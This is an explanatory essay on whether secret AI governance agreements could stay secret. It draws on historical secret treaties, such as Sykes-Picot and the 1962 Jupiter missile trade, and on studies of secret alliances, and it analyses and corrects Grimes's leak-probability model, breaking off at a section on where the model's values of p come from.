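# Can secret agreements about AI stay secret?

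## What a secret agreement is and what it means for one to last

A secret agreement is an arrangement, legally binding or not, whose existence or terms the parties hide from someone. Governments have made such agreements for centuries. Deeks (2017), in *A (Qualified) Defense of Secret Agreements*, estimated that the United States concludes about a dozen legally binding ones a year, and probably many more that bind only politically. Such agreements now cover AI too. In August 2026 leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary White House framework that lets the government review their most capable models before release, and the administration did not plan to publish it, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

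Future safety agreements might be secret too. Two rival governments could agree to limit the training of dangerous systems and want to keep the agreement secret, perhaps because each fears looking weak at home. Whether that is a serious option depends on how long they could keep it secret and whether they would still follow it if it became public. There is some truth both in the view that everything leaks and in the view that governments can keep secrets for decades. These views conflict less than they seem to, because "secret" and "last" each have more than one meaning.

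### Existence, gist and text

An outsider may know that an agreement exists, roughly what it says (its gist), or its exact wording (its text). For example, the White House announced that its AI framework was done, but according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, officials would not disclose what was in it or who had seen it. Part of the gist came out within days. Nolan described reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, and that developers may hand these over for up to 30 days before launch. The text did not come out, and in mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed the range of models covered among the things the public did not know.

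*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010), by the legal scholar David Pozen, bases a theory of government secrecy on the difference between hiding that a secret exists and hiding what it contains. A secret is deep when a small group of similarly placed officials conceals even the fact that there is something to conceal. It is shallow when the public understands that officials are withholding something and can make some estimate of what. The terms come from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who gave the example of an employee whose boss holds a closed meeting about her performance. The employee can ask questions, push for answers, or look for another job if she hears about the meeting, but she can't respond at all if she doesn't. Pozen places secrets on a continuum from deep to shallow, and expects that as more people learn a secret exists, more of them will try to work out the rest. So once an agreement's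 existence is no longer secret, the agreement is also harder to protect at the other two levels.

Whether a secret is deep or shallow depends on how narrowly one describes what is hidden. Pozen calls this the problem of specification. During the Second World War, every American could assume that the government was developing new weapons, but hardly anyone could have guessed at an atomic one. The same problem arises with AI. Anyone who reads a newspaper knows that Washington and Beijing talk about AI, but that is far from knowing that they have agreed on a particular limit. "Exposure" should therefore mean the moment when those from whom the parties hid an agreement learn of it, at a stated level of detail. A general suspicion that governments are hiding something does not count.

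Keeping an agreement secret is different from protecting the data used to check compliance with it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "confidentiality" to mean protecting models, data and code from theft and other unauthorised access while someone checks them. One of its examples is a requirement to test future models for how far they would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before large-scale deployment. That rule could be public while the models under test stayed confidential. A proposal for confidential checking is therefore not a proposal for a secret treaty, and progress on one does not show that the other would work.

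### Secret from whom

An agreement can be secret from rival states, allies, the legislature, the general public or the parties' own staff, and the reasons for secrecy differ for each. Deeks gives five reasons why states hide their commitments. Disclosure may defeat the agreement's purpose, as with an arrangement to share intelligence from a classified source. States may be willing to speak frankly about subjects such as their nuclear weapons only in private. A partner government may not want to seem to have given up sovereignty. The governments may expect their own publics to object. Finally, the agreement may be of doubtful legality. A foreign enemy is the obvious party to hide an agreement from for the first reason, but a much less obvious one for the last three.

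The parties to a secret agreement about AI may be rivals. If the United States and China made one, each would know all about it, and they would be hiding it from third countries, including allies, which might be planning on the assumption that no such deal existed. A secret agreement among allies would be hidden mainly from their rival.

Pozen places a programme that the executive discloses to the other branches of government, but not to the public, around the middle of the scale, partly because legislators come from competing parties and have a motive to expose one another's misdeeds.

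Some staff have to know about a secret agreement. From here on, "insider" means anyone who is told about an agreement in order to negotiate it, carry it out or check it. An engineer can follow an instruction to stop a training run without learning that a foreign government asked for it, but someone who does know has to write the instruction. Who the insiders are matters as well as how many there are. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If only the agency's leaders and a few people in the White House know, the insiders have similar training and loyalties. Adding several lawyers from the Justice Department, whose job is to enforce the law, changes the likely outcome even though it barely increases the number of insiders.

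A deal that every intelligence service knows about can still be unknown to voters. The Korean War is the standard illustration. In late 1951 and early 1952 American intelligence agencies concluded that as many as 30,000 Russians were taking part and that Soviet pilots were flying more than 150 aircraft in daily combat. Moscow hid this from the world, and Washington, having found out, kept quiet as well until it declassified the documents about half a century later. Winter-Levy (2019), in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, a review of Austin Carson's book *Secret Wars*, gives Carson's explanation: both governments wanted to keep a limited war limited, and an angry public at home could have forced their hands. (Carson has mostly tacit cooperation in mind, so this was not an agreement in the sense defined above. The gap between what spies and voters knew is real all the same.)

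A foreign intelligence service might learn of a hidden limit on AI training within weeks, while voters in the countries that agreed to it hear nothing for decades. The secrecy has then failed if the parties were hiding the limit from that service, but succeeded if they were hiding it from their voters. Even widespread knowledge doesn't necessarily mean that secrecy has failed, because governments often refuse to confirm what everybody knows. Winter-Levy stresses this distinction between knowledge and acknowledgement, since admitting to a secret programme is a political decision with its own consequences.

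### Two ways to last

An agreement can last by staying secret, meaning it has not yet been exposed, or by staying in force, meaning the parties still treat it as governing what they do. Neither implies the other, so there are four combinations. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Still in force | No longer in force |
|---|---|---|
| **Still secret** | Two governments agree to keep AI out of one part of their nuclear command systems. Ten years later both comply and no outsider knows. | Two governments cap the size of training runs. A new president drops the cap after a year, and neither side ever mentions it. |
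| **Exposed** | A newspaper prints a company's private promise to let a ministry test each new model. Both confirm it and carry on. | Two AI developers privately agree to delay a product. An employee reveals the deal, regulators open an inquiry, and the developers abandon it. |

Agreements in the top right-hand box are hard to count because they ended unnoticed and left nothing for outsiders to find. Those in the top left-hand box are no easier to see while they remain there. Deeks likewise notes that many secret commitments between states have not become public, and perhaps never will.

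Staying in force also means something different for a treaty than for a voluntary arrangement. Under the modern law of treaties, secrecy does not affect a treaty's legal force, and the treaty still binds the parties after a leak. Members of the United Nations have a duty to register their treaties, and a party to an unregistered one may not invoke it before a UN body such as the International Court of Justice, but the treaty remains valid. A voluntary framework is not legally binding. It is in force only as long as the parties keep doing what they said they would do, and they can stop if a leak makes that embarrassing enough.

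How long an agreement must stay secret depends on what the secrecy is for. Pozen argues that the timing of disclosure matters mainly in relation to the decision it might affect. If the public learns of the assassination plot the morning after, it is too late to influence the decision, so he would still count the plot as a deep secret. An agreement to hold back one model for six months may need to stay secret only for those six months. A standing limit on what two countries may build could need to stay secret for as long as it applies, which might be decades.

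### Three kinds of AI arrangement

AI arrangements can run from state to state, from company to government, or from company to company.

The most prominent recent AI agreements between states are public. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The deal also included a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should remain in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). That silence doesn't show that a secret agreement exists, because outsiders can't tell whether there is a hidden text or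 no text at all.

The White House framework is the main current example of a secret agreement between companies and governments. It has been kept from the general public and from much of the industry. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the briefing room when officials discussed it.

Two AI companies might, for example, promise to warn each other when they discover a dangerous ability in their models, or to hold back a release until both have fixed the same flaw. They would probably want to hide such an agreement from regulators, among others, because competition authorities tend to be suspicious of rivals who privately agree to slow down.

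All three kinds of arrangement are likely to concern frontier models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "frontier AI" for particularly capable general-purpose AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability, rather than by a fixed threshold of size or computing power, and says the boundary will move as the technology does. This definition is sensible for research but awkward for an agreement, because someone who learns that a deal covers "frontier models" still cannot tell which models it covers this year.

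Drafters who want a firmer limit often define it in terms of compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes compute as specialised chips together with the data centres and electricity that run them. The parties can count it in chips or in the arithmetical operations that go into training a model. But the same paper cites an estimate that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that pace it would grow roughly a thousandfold in five years, so a fixed cap would soon mean something quite different from what the parties intended. They would have to keep renegotiating it, and each round would produce more documents and possibly more insiders.

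Parties to an agreement use verification to check that the others are keeping it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification mechanisms as processes or tools that raise one party's confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to confirm both that a state has described its declared uses of compute accurately and that it has no undeclared uses, such as in a hidden data centre.

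### Secret agreements and covert violations

That hidden data centre would be a covert violation, meaning a concealed breach of an agreement, rather than a secret agreement. Suppose two states sign and publish a treaty that caps training runs, and one of them builds an undeclared facility inside a mountain. That state is hiding the breach from the other signatory, the party most eager to discover it. In a secret agreement, the signatories hide the agreement itself from outsiders, and each has its own reasons to protect the secret. So the history of clandestine weapons programmes is only limited evidence of how well two governments can keep a joint secret.

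The two can also occur together. A state can cheat on a secret agreement, and its partner cannot then complain in public without exposing the deal. Or the secret agreement may breach a promise that the parties have made openly to others. States could use secret agreements to conceal violations of their existing legal commitments, but *Introduction to the Symposium on Megan Donaldson* (2018), which opens a set of essays on the history of secret treaties, remarks that they do not seem to do so. Deeks similarly found that few of the secret commitments that have surfaced clearly violate the UN Charter. One possible reason is that breaking the rules with a partner is riskier than breaking them alone, since the deal may leak or the partner may change its mind. Another, which Deeks also allows for, is that the worst agreements are still secret.

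## How long secret treaties have stayed secret

Some secret treaties became public after eighteen months and others after forty years. The table covers eight agreements made between 1915 and 1969. The times run from the date of each agreement until the general public could learn of it, even if a foreign embassy found out earlier. The numbers of insiders are rough estimates, because hardly anyone kept a list.

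| Agreement | Insiders | Existence | Gist | Text | How it came out | Still in force then? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty of London, April 1915 | Hundreds, in four governments | Suspected within weeks | Rumours early, confirmed after 2½ years | 2½ years | Revolution in Russia | Yes |
| Sykes–Picot, May 1916 | Dozens to hundreds, in three governments | 1½ years | 1½ years | 1½ years | Revolution in Russia | Yes |
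| Molotov–Ribbentrop secret protocol, August 1939 | Dozens | Suspected within weeks | Suspected within weeks | 7 years | Captured German files | No, Germany broke it in 1941 |
| Protocol of Sèvres, October 1956 | Dozens, in three governments | Alleged within weeks | About 10 years | 40 years | Participants, then a surviving copy | No, it was a plan for one war |
| US–Japan understanding on nuclear-armed ships, January 1960 | Hundreds over time | 14 to 21 years | 14 to 21 years | About 40 years | Retired officials, then archives | Yes |
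| Jupiter missile trade, October 1962 | Nine Americans, unknown number of Soviets | 7 years (a hint) | 12 years, confirmed after 26 | No agreed text; Soviet cable after 32 years | Memoirs, then archives | No, complete in six months |
| Nixon–Meir understanding, September 1969 | Two in the room, a few aides | 20 to 30 years | 20 to 30 years | None known | Journalists and historians | Apparently |
| Nixon–Satō minute on Okinawa, November 1969 | Four at first | 25 years | 25 years | 25 years; signed copy after 40 | A negotiator's book | Doubtful |

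Outsiders often learned the gist of a secret treaty long before they saw its text. In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union publicly promised not to attack each other and, in a secret protocol, divided Poland and the Baltic region between them. The morning after the signing, Hans von Herwarth, an anti-Nazi diplomat at the German embassy in Moscow, told the American diplomat Charles Bohlen what the protocol contained. A few weeks later the two armies met in the middle of Poland, and newspaper readers could infer that the two countries had agreed to divide it. The text stayed hidden until the Allies captured a microfilm of German foreign ministry files. An American newspaper printed the text in 1946, but the Soviet government kept denying the protocol's existence until 1989.

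In the Suez plot of 1956, Britain, France and Israel secretly agreed at Sèvres, outside Paris, that Israel would invade Egypt and that Britain and France would then intervene, supposedly to separate the combatants. Critics alleged collusion almost at once. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, told the House of Commons that there had been no foreknowledge of the Israeli attack. He had already sent officials back to Paris to have every copy of the agreement destroyed, but the Israelis had taken theirs home. Participants confirmed the collusion about ten years later, and the Israeli copy surfaced in 1996.

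In January 1960, Japan's foreign minister and the American ambassador initialled a secret record of discussion. Washington read it as allowing American ships carrying nuclear weapons to call at Japanese ports without the formal consultation that the new security treaty required. For decades, Japan's government told voters that no nuclear weapons entered the country. A retired American admiral hinted at the arrangement in 1974, and a former ambassador, Edwin Reischauer, described it openly in 1981. The government kept denying it until an opposition party won power in 2009 and ordered an inquiry.

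The same inquiry looked at a second document, in which Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Eisaku Satō agreed that the United States could bring nuclear weapons back to Okinawa in an emergency. Satō's envoy Kei Wakaizumi had revealed it in a 1994 book, and Satō's signed copy turned up among his family's papers in 2009. Satō seems never to have passed the document on to his successors, so it is doubtful that it bound anybody after he left office.

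The duration of secrecy is hardest to determine for Nixon's understanding with Golda Meir, the Israeli prime minister. The two met alone, and no record of their conversation has surfaced. According to historians' reconstructions, Israel agreed not to test or announce nuclear weapons, and the United States agreed to stop pressing it to give them up. As far as outsiders can tell, both governments still act on the understanding.

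### A change of regime: the treaties of 1915 and 1916

In the Treaty of London, Britain, France and Russia promised Italy a large piece of Austria-Hungary, among other territory, if it joined the war on their side. A year later, in the Sykes-Picot agreement, Britain and France settled how to divide the Arab lands of the Ottoman Empire, with Russia's assent. Frano Supilo, a Croatian politician whose countrymen stood to end up under Italian rule, learned the outline of the Treaty of London in Petrograd while it was still being negotiated. But the public in the countries fighting the war had no text of either agreement, and ordinarily might have waited decades for one.

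The Bolsheviks took Petrograd in November 1917 and the next day issued a decree on peace that promised to publish the secret treaties in full. Officials at the foreign ministry refused to work for Leon Trotsky, the new commissar for foreign affairs, and it took his people about two weeks to get the keys to the safes. Russian newspapers began printing the documents in late November, and the *Manchester Guardian* had translations within days.

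The treaties came out because one of the governments holding copies fell, and its successor had opposite interests. The Bolsheviks had signed nothing, wanted Russia out of the war, and hoped to persuade soldiers everywhere that they were dying for other people's land. This would have happened even if the hundreds of officials in London, Paris, Rome and Petrograd who knew about the treaties had all kept silent. The other signatories could not prevent the exposure, however carefully they had guarded their own copies. Because the papers were all in one place, several agreements came out together, mostly with their full wording.

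Even if its officials are discreet, each additional party to a secret treaty adds a risk of exposure, because its government may collapse, lose a war or give way to a hostile successor. Germany's defeat in 1945 exposed the Molotov–Ribbentrop protocol, and Japan's 2009 election led to a similar disclosure through a peaceful change of government.

### A handful of people: the Jupiter trade

On 27 October 1962, Nikita Khrushchev demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey in exchange for the withdrawal of Soviet nuclear missiles from Cuba, which were close to operational. President Kennedy's formal reply offered only a promise not to invade Cuba. That evening he sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would go as well. Dobrynin (1962), in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry,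 Meeting with Robert Kennedy*, reported Robert Kennedy as saying that removing them would take four to five months, and that the president could say nothing in public about Turkey because an announcement would damage NATO, to which Turkey belonged. Robert Kennedy added that only two or three people in Washington knew, apart from his brother and himself.

More people knew, and the participants never agreed on how many. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, remembered six people at the meeting that settled the offer. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, counted nine and named them. Both accounts appear in a collection of documents from the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. According to Bundy, the nine agreed that nobody outside the room would hear of the message. They also gave Moscow a reason to keep quiet, since any Soviet reference to the assurance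 would void it.

The Americans tried to avoid leaving a record. When Khrushchev sent a private letter to confirm the bargain, Robert Kennedy handed it back the next day. According to Dobrynin's report, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022), he worried that such a letter could ruin his political career, saying "who knows where and when such letters can surface." President Kennedy misled three of his predecessors about the deal by telephone. He also secretly edited a magazine article that portrayed Adlai Stevenson, the adviser who had first urged a missile trade, as an appeaser.

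Carrying out the deal was at least as delicate as hiding the conversation, because two allied governments had to agree to give up missiles they valued. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2023) show how officials managed it. They called the removal modernisation and sent submarines armed with newer Polaris missiles to the Mediterranean as a replacement. To make the removal from Turkey less conspicuous, they also removed the Jupiters in Italy, which Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin had not discussed. The State Department told its embassies not to help photographers, but advised against stopping anyone from photographing the trucks because that would have looked mysterious. The Air Force dismantled the missiles without knowing about the deal. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, recalled telling the Pentagon lawyer in charge not to ask why he had the job, because "I'm not going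 to tell you." The last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April 1963.

After that the parties had nothing left to carry out, and the secret came out gradually. Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir of 1969 gave the first public sign that he and Dobrynin had discussed the Jupiters at all, though it denied any bargain. Sorensen, who had edited the book, admitted twenty years later that he had cut the passages in which Kennedy's diary called the missiles part of the deal. In 1970 İsmet İnönü, who had been Turkey's prime minister during the crisis, told parliament that the Turks had learned in 1963 of a deal. How they learned is still unclear. Khrushchev's memoirs stated the exchange outright in 1974. Former American officials kept denying it until Bundy confirmed it in 1988.

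Bundy wrote that there was no leak, and that may well be true of the nine American insiders. It's less clear that the secret lasted 26 years. Khrushchev had publicly demanded that the US remove its missiles from Turkey in exchange for the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba, and both sets were then removed. The insiders were hiding the link between two public events. Khrushchev's memoirs described that link in 1974, so for its last fourteen years the secret depended on readers believing Washington's account over his.

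### Why one lasted longer

The obvious difference is that there were nine insiders on the American side, compared with hundreds across four governments. The smaller number surely helped, because each of the nine could be fairly sure who had talked if the story came out. But it can't explain the whole difference, because no insider exposed the treaties of 1915 and 1916.

Written records also mattered, and even this oral agreement left several. Dobrynin sent a cable, and Robert Kennedy wrote both a diary and a top-secret account of returning the letter. If people who wanted to embarrass the Soviet government had overthrown it in 1965, they could have published the cable, as Trotsky published the Treaty of London. The Soviet Union's survival for another 29 years helped keep the Jupiter trade secret. It fell in 1991, and an English translation of the cable appeared in 1994.

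The two deals also needed secrecy for very different lengths of time. The Jupiter trade was complete within six months, but the Treaty of London had to stay secret until the war ended, because only then could Italy collect its territory. In this respect, a promise to hold back one AI model for half a year resembles the Jupiter trade, while a standing limit on training compute is more like the Treaty of London.

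Khrushchev's silence is harder to explain. He had good reason to boast about the trade, since without it he seemed simply to have backed down. The threat to void the deal could restrain him only until the missiles were gone, yet he said nothing during his remaining year and a half in office. Perhaps he valued better relations with Washington more than the credit. The secret depended on a rival leader staying quiet, and the Americans couldn't control him.

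### What the counts show

Individual cases might be unusual, so a large dataset would help. The longest list is Grosek (2007), *Secret Treaties of History*, which covers about 970 secret treaties made between 499 and 2005 by more than 110 nations and other political entities. Each entry gives the parties, the place and date of signature, a note on background or content, and at least one source for the text or for credible information. The book is an index for finding the texts. It doesn't record how many people knew about a treaty or when outsiders learned of it, so it isn't enough to calculate how long the treaties stayed secret on average, although someone could use it as a starting point.

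Kuo (2020) found in *Secrecy among Friends* that more than 80 per cent of the military alliance ties between states from 1870 to 1916 were partly or completely secret. Secret military treaties were almost non-existent outside that period. Conservative autocracies dominated the period when secrecy was most common. This counts against an older explanation, that leaders hide alliances to escape constraints at home, because those constraints would make democracies especially prone to secrecy.

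Kuo's own explanation is that secrecy spreads from one agreement to the next. If a state with a hidden alliance signs a public treaty with someone else, the hidden partner will wonder whether it now ranks second and whether the new commitment conflicts with the promise made to it. To avoid that, the hidden partner presses the state to keep later agreements secret too. A state with more secret partners faces more of this pressure. In the statistical tests, states that had joined secret pacts were more likely to choose secrecy in later ones.

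*The logic of secret alliances* (Bils and Smith, 2025) examines why states form secret alliances even though an alliance can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about it. In its mathematical model, an alliance combines its members' strength, but making it public may show a third state that a government it thought friendly is an adversary. When states are very unsure about one another's loyalties, the harm from revealing this outweighs the deterrent benefit, and allies choose secrecy. After 1945, loyalties were clearer because the world had split into two blocs, and nuclear weapons made public alliances much more valuable as deterrents. That would explain why secret alliances were the norm before the First World War and had almost disappeared by the Cold War.

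The two explanations are compatible, since uncertainty could have started the practice and pressure from existing partners could have kept it going. But they differ on what would bring it back. For Bils and Smith, a world with several great powers and shifting loyalties would be enough, while Kuo's mechanism also needs states that already have secret partners.

Successful secrecy can be dangerous in itself. A state with a hidden ally knows it is stronger than it looks, but its opponent does not, so both may expect to win a fight. In a 2016 article, Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub found that conflict was more likely where secret alliances created such mutual optimism.

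These studies cover when states choose secrecy and what results from it, but none measures how long the alliances stayed secret. They can include only alliances that eventually became known.

### Did secret treaties die out after 1918?

According to a popular account of the twentieth century, secret treaties disappeared after the First World War. *Secret Diplomacy*, a book from the years after the Armistice, describes a general belief that secret diplomacy and ever-growing armaments had led Europe into the war. Woodrow Wilson called for open covenants, and the League of Nations required its members to register and publish their treaties. Kuo's figures, in which covert alliances nearly disappear, seem to fit this account.

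In *The Survival of the Secret Treaty*, the legal historian Donaldson (2017) challenges the assumption that transparency kept increasing. She uses public debates and foreign ministry archives to trace how secret treaties persisted, even in liberal democracies. Some agreements were only partly secret. In 1920 France and Belgium told the League of Nations that they had a military understanding and registered the letters approving it, but kept the accord itself secret. Only military delegates signed France's military accord with Poland the following year, as though it dealt with technical matters. But according to a later French memorandum, it contained political articles, including the cases in which the two countries had to cooperate.

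In August 1939 Britain and Poland signed a treaty promising help against attack by a "European power", and a secret protocol specified that this meant Germany. That October a minister told Parliament that German aggression was the main concern, but the protocol was not published until 1945. Britain also reached an understanding with Italy about the Red Sea in 1927. In 1937 the foreign secretary made its gist public by telling the Commons what British policy there was, but officials kept hiding the existence of written terms.

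Donaldson's evidence and Kuo's figures conflict less than they appear to. Kuo counts military alliances, which do seem to have become much more public. That count excludes deals such as a missile trade or a promise to stop asking about a nuclear programme. It also excludes side agreements like the American understandings with Japan, which were attached to an alliance whose treaty was public. Governments went on making secret agreements on other subjects and by less formal means, such as minutes, side letters and spoken assurances. The decline of secret alliances is therefore poor evidence that states have become unable or unwilling to make other secret agreements.

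Secrecy was not universal before 1914 either. Donaldson cites an 1878 British Foreign Office memorandum that listed only about ten secret treaties of alliance Britain had made since the start of the century, although Britain had also made other kinds of secret treaties. The decades Kuo studied look more like a peak in secrecy than the norm before the League.

### The agreements that never came out

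All of this evidence has a serious weakness, because no dataset includes secret treaties that nobody has discovered. Every agreement in the table has become public, and so have all 970 of Grosek's.

Many secret agreements may be missing from the compilations. At Deeks's rate of about a dozen a year, the United States alone would have made about 720 binding secret agreements between 1945 and 2005, roughly three quarters of the number Grosek found for the whole world over fifteen centuries. The definitions may differ, and the rate may have been lower in the past, but the gap is hard to explain unless the compilations omit most such agreements.

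The secret agreements we know of from recent decades are skewed most towards those that came out quickly, because slower ones have had less time to emerge. Suppose that every secret agreement comes out within a hundred years and that each year is equally likely. The average agreement then stays secret for fifty years. All those signed in 1906 would be public by now. Only a fifth of those signed in 2006 would be public, and these would have stayed secret for ten years on average. Comparing the two groups would suggest that secrets now last a fifth as long as they used to, even though nothing had changed. Newspapers reported the 2023 arrangement to restrict exports of chip-making equipment to China almost at once, but quick reports of recent deals are not by themselves evidence that secrets have become harder to keep.

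The sample is also skewed towards certain countries. *The Substance of Secret Agreements and the Role of Government Lawyers* (Deeks 2018) concentrates on American agreements, partly because the United States very likely makes more than its share and partly because its active press has made more known about them than about other states' agreements. Historians also look hardest for deals connected with wars and crises, so a secret protocol on fishing rights could stay secret for a century because nobody is interested enough to look for it.

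Lists of secret treaties also tend to leave out secrets that leaked very quickly, which makes secrecy look easier than it is. The Hoare–Laval plan of 1935, a British and French scheme to give Italy much of Ethiopia, reached the newspapers within days and never became a treaty. Some of the evidence is also false. In 1924 a German newspaper printed a fake secret military treaty between France and Czechoslovakia, presenting it as real. Donaldson describes the fake as a gift to both governments, which could issue truthful denials.

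Not every secret agreement comes out quickly. Governments have kept the text of an agreement hidden for forty years, and a small group has withheld confirmation for a quarter of a century. The selection problem strengthens this conclusion, because undiscovered agreements could only add to the examples of long secrecy.

A change of regime also remains a danger, because it can expose a treaty through no fault of the people who knew about it. One case is enough to show this, and there are at least two good ones, from 1917 and 1945. The known cases probably exaggerate the share of secrets that come out this way, because fallen governments leave their archives to people with an interest in opening them.

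For most of the agreements in the table, the gist came out before the text. The gap may be smaller among secret agreements in general, because historians tend to look for a document after hearing a rumour, so agreements that never produced a rumour are the least likely to be in the table. The drop in secret alliances immediately after 1916 is fairly certain, since historians have had decades to go through many of the interwar files. The Cold War figures are less reliable.

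The table does not contain enough information to calculate how long secret agreements stay secret on average, or the probability that a new one will stay secret for ten years. Either calculation would require knowing how many secret agreements governments made, including those that are still secret.

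## Calculating the chance of a leak

Another way to estimate how long an agreement will stay secret is to use the number of people who know about it and the chance that each of them will reveal it. The best-known attempt is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), in which the physicist David Robert Grimes tested popular conspiracy theories by estimating how long a hoax such as a faked moon landing could have stayed secret if it had happened. The same arithmetic applies to a secret agreement, whose insiders also have to keep quiet year after year.

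### The Grimes model

Suppose N people know a secret, and each has the same small chance p of exposing it in any one year, on purpose or by accident. Each person's chance of keeping it for the year is 1 − p. If they act independently, the chance that they all keep it is the product of their individual chances, (1 − p)^N. So the chance that at least one exposes it that year is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Grimes then treats this figure as the average number of exposing leaks per year, and assumes that leaks arrive at random at that steady rate, as radioactive decays do. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. If the average rate is r per year, the chance of no leak at all in t years is exp(−rt), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The chance L that the secret has come out by year t is therefore

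L = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N]).

With 1,000 insiders who each have a one in 100,000 chance per year of exposing the secret, the square bracket comes to about 0.01, and L after ten years is about 9.5 per cent. The model covers only exposure by insiders, so it leaves out journalists who work the secret out from public records, spies who steal a copy, and hostile successor governments like the one that opened the Russian safes in 1917.

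Grimes estimated p from three American scandals. In 2013, the contractor Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, a National Security Agency (NSA) programme that collected internet users' data. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service watched African-American men with syphilis for decades without properly treating them, until Peter Buxtun, a former employee of the service, went to the press. In the third case, Frederic Whitehurst, a scientist at the FBI laboratory, exposed unreliable forensic work there. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each scandal broke, and solved for p.

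| Case | People (N) | Years until exposure | p, per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ (1 in 245,000) |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ (1 in 238,000) |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ (1 in 4,100) |

He used the lowest value throughout, to favour the conspirators. Even so, if all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak had known of a moon hoax, it would have had a 95 per cent chance of coming out within 3.7 years. For a secret to have less than a 5 per cent chance of exposure over five years, no more than about 2,500 people could know it. Over 25 years, the limit was about 500.

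### Errors in the formula

Grimes also modelled a secret whose insiders gradually die, by putting the shrinking N straight into the formula. His curves rose for a few decades and then fell, which would mean that a secret was less likely to have come out by year 50 than by year 30. A reader with the username nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. Within weeks Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, published a version that adds up the risk from each moment, L = 1 − exp(−∫φ(t)dt), where φ(t) is the value of the square bracket at time t. Here, deaths among the insiders can slow the rise in risk but never reverse it. The results for a constant number of insiders did not change.

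The corrected formula still has another problem. The term in square brackets is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, but Grimes uses it as an average number of leaks, which can. The formula therefore gives at most a 63 per cent chance of exposure in the first year, or 1 − exp(−1), however many people know the secret, and it takes at least three years to reach 95 per cent. This three-year minimum is the main reason his estimates for the largest conspiracies, with between 400,000 and 740,000 members, all fall between 3.1 and 3.7 years.

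The cap also depends on the unit of time. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) extended the model to let the number of insiders grow as more researchers published on the disease. He counted in weeks instead of years and divided the yearly p by 52. He found that a cover-up by ten telecoms companies with 2.1 million employees would have an even chance of exposure within five weeks. With the same p, the yearly formula can't give an answer below 36 weeks for any conspiracy, so the choice of unit alone makes this estimate at least seven times longer.

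The repair is simple. Replace the square bracket with the leak rate λ, the expected number of exposing leaks per year, which is roughly N × p. Then

L = 1 − exp(−Npt).

The two formulas give nearly the same result for small groups, since (1 − p)^N is close to 1 − Np when Np is small. But for the moon hoax, the time to reach a 95 per cent chance of a leak falls from 3.7 years to 1.8.

The repaired version can also drop the assumption that all insiders are equally likely to talk, because λ is the sum of their individual chances. One resentful technician with a 5 per cent yearly chance of talking adds more to λ than 200 loyal colleagues who each have a one in 5,000 chance. This fits Pozen's point that a few lawyers from the Justice Department could change the prospects of an assassination plot.

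### A worked example

Suppose a government and several AI companies make a secret agreement that has to last five years. The table uses λ = Np with Grimes's lowest and highest values for p, and adds a 25-year period for comparison.

| Insiders | 5 years, low p | 5 years, high p | 25 years, low p | 25 years, high p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 1% | 0.1% | 6% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 12% | 1% | 46% |
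| 2,000 | 4% | 91% | 18% | Almost 100% |

With 2,000 insiders, the agreement is either very likely to stay secret for five years or very likely to leak, depending on which scandal is used to estimate p. Keeping the five-year risk to 5 per cent allows about 2,500 insiders at the lower value of p, but only 42 at the higher one. Planners can therefore use the model to compare plans, since halving the number of insiders halves λ whatever p is, but not to determine whether a plan with 2,000 insiders is safe.

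Very small groups are unlikely to leak in any column. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, a philosophical analysis of arguments like Grimes's, Ross likewise observes that such arguments can't rule out a conspiracy that starts small and never has to recruit. The nine Americans who knew about the Jupiter missile trade would have had about a 6 per cent chance of exposing it in 26 years, even at the FBI rate.

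An analyst who doesn't know p might treat the two values as equally likely. The chance that 2,000 insiders expose the agreement within five years is then 48 per cent, the average of 4 and 91. If five years pass without a leak, the low value becomes much more plausible, because a group with the high value would probably have leaked by then. The odds in favour of the low value rise to about 11 to 1, and the chance of exposure in the next five years falls to 11 per cent. It falls because the analyst has learned something about the group, not because its members have become more discreet. Forecasts should therefore change as an agreement ages, and uncertainty is greatest at the start, when governments have to decide whether to rely on secrecy.

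### Where the values of p come from

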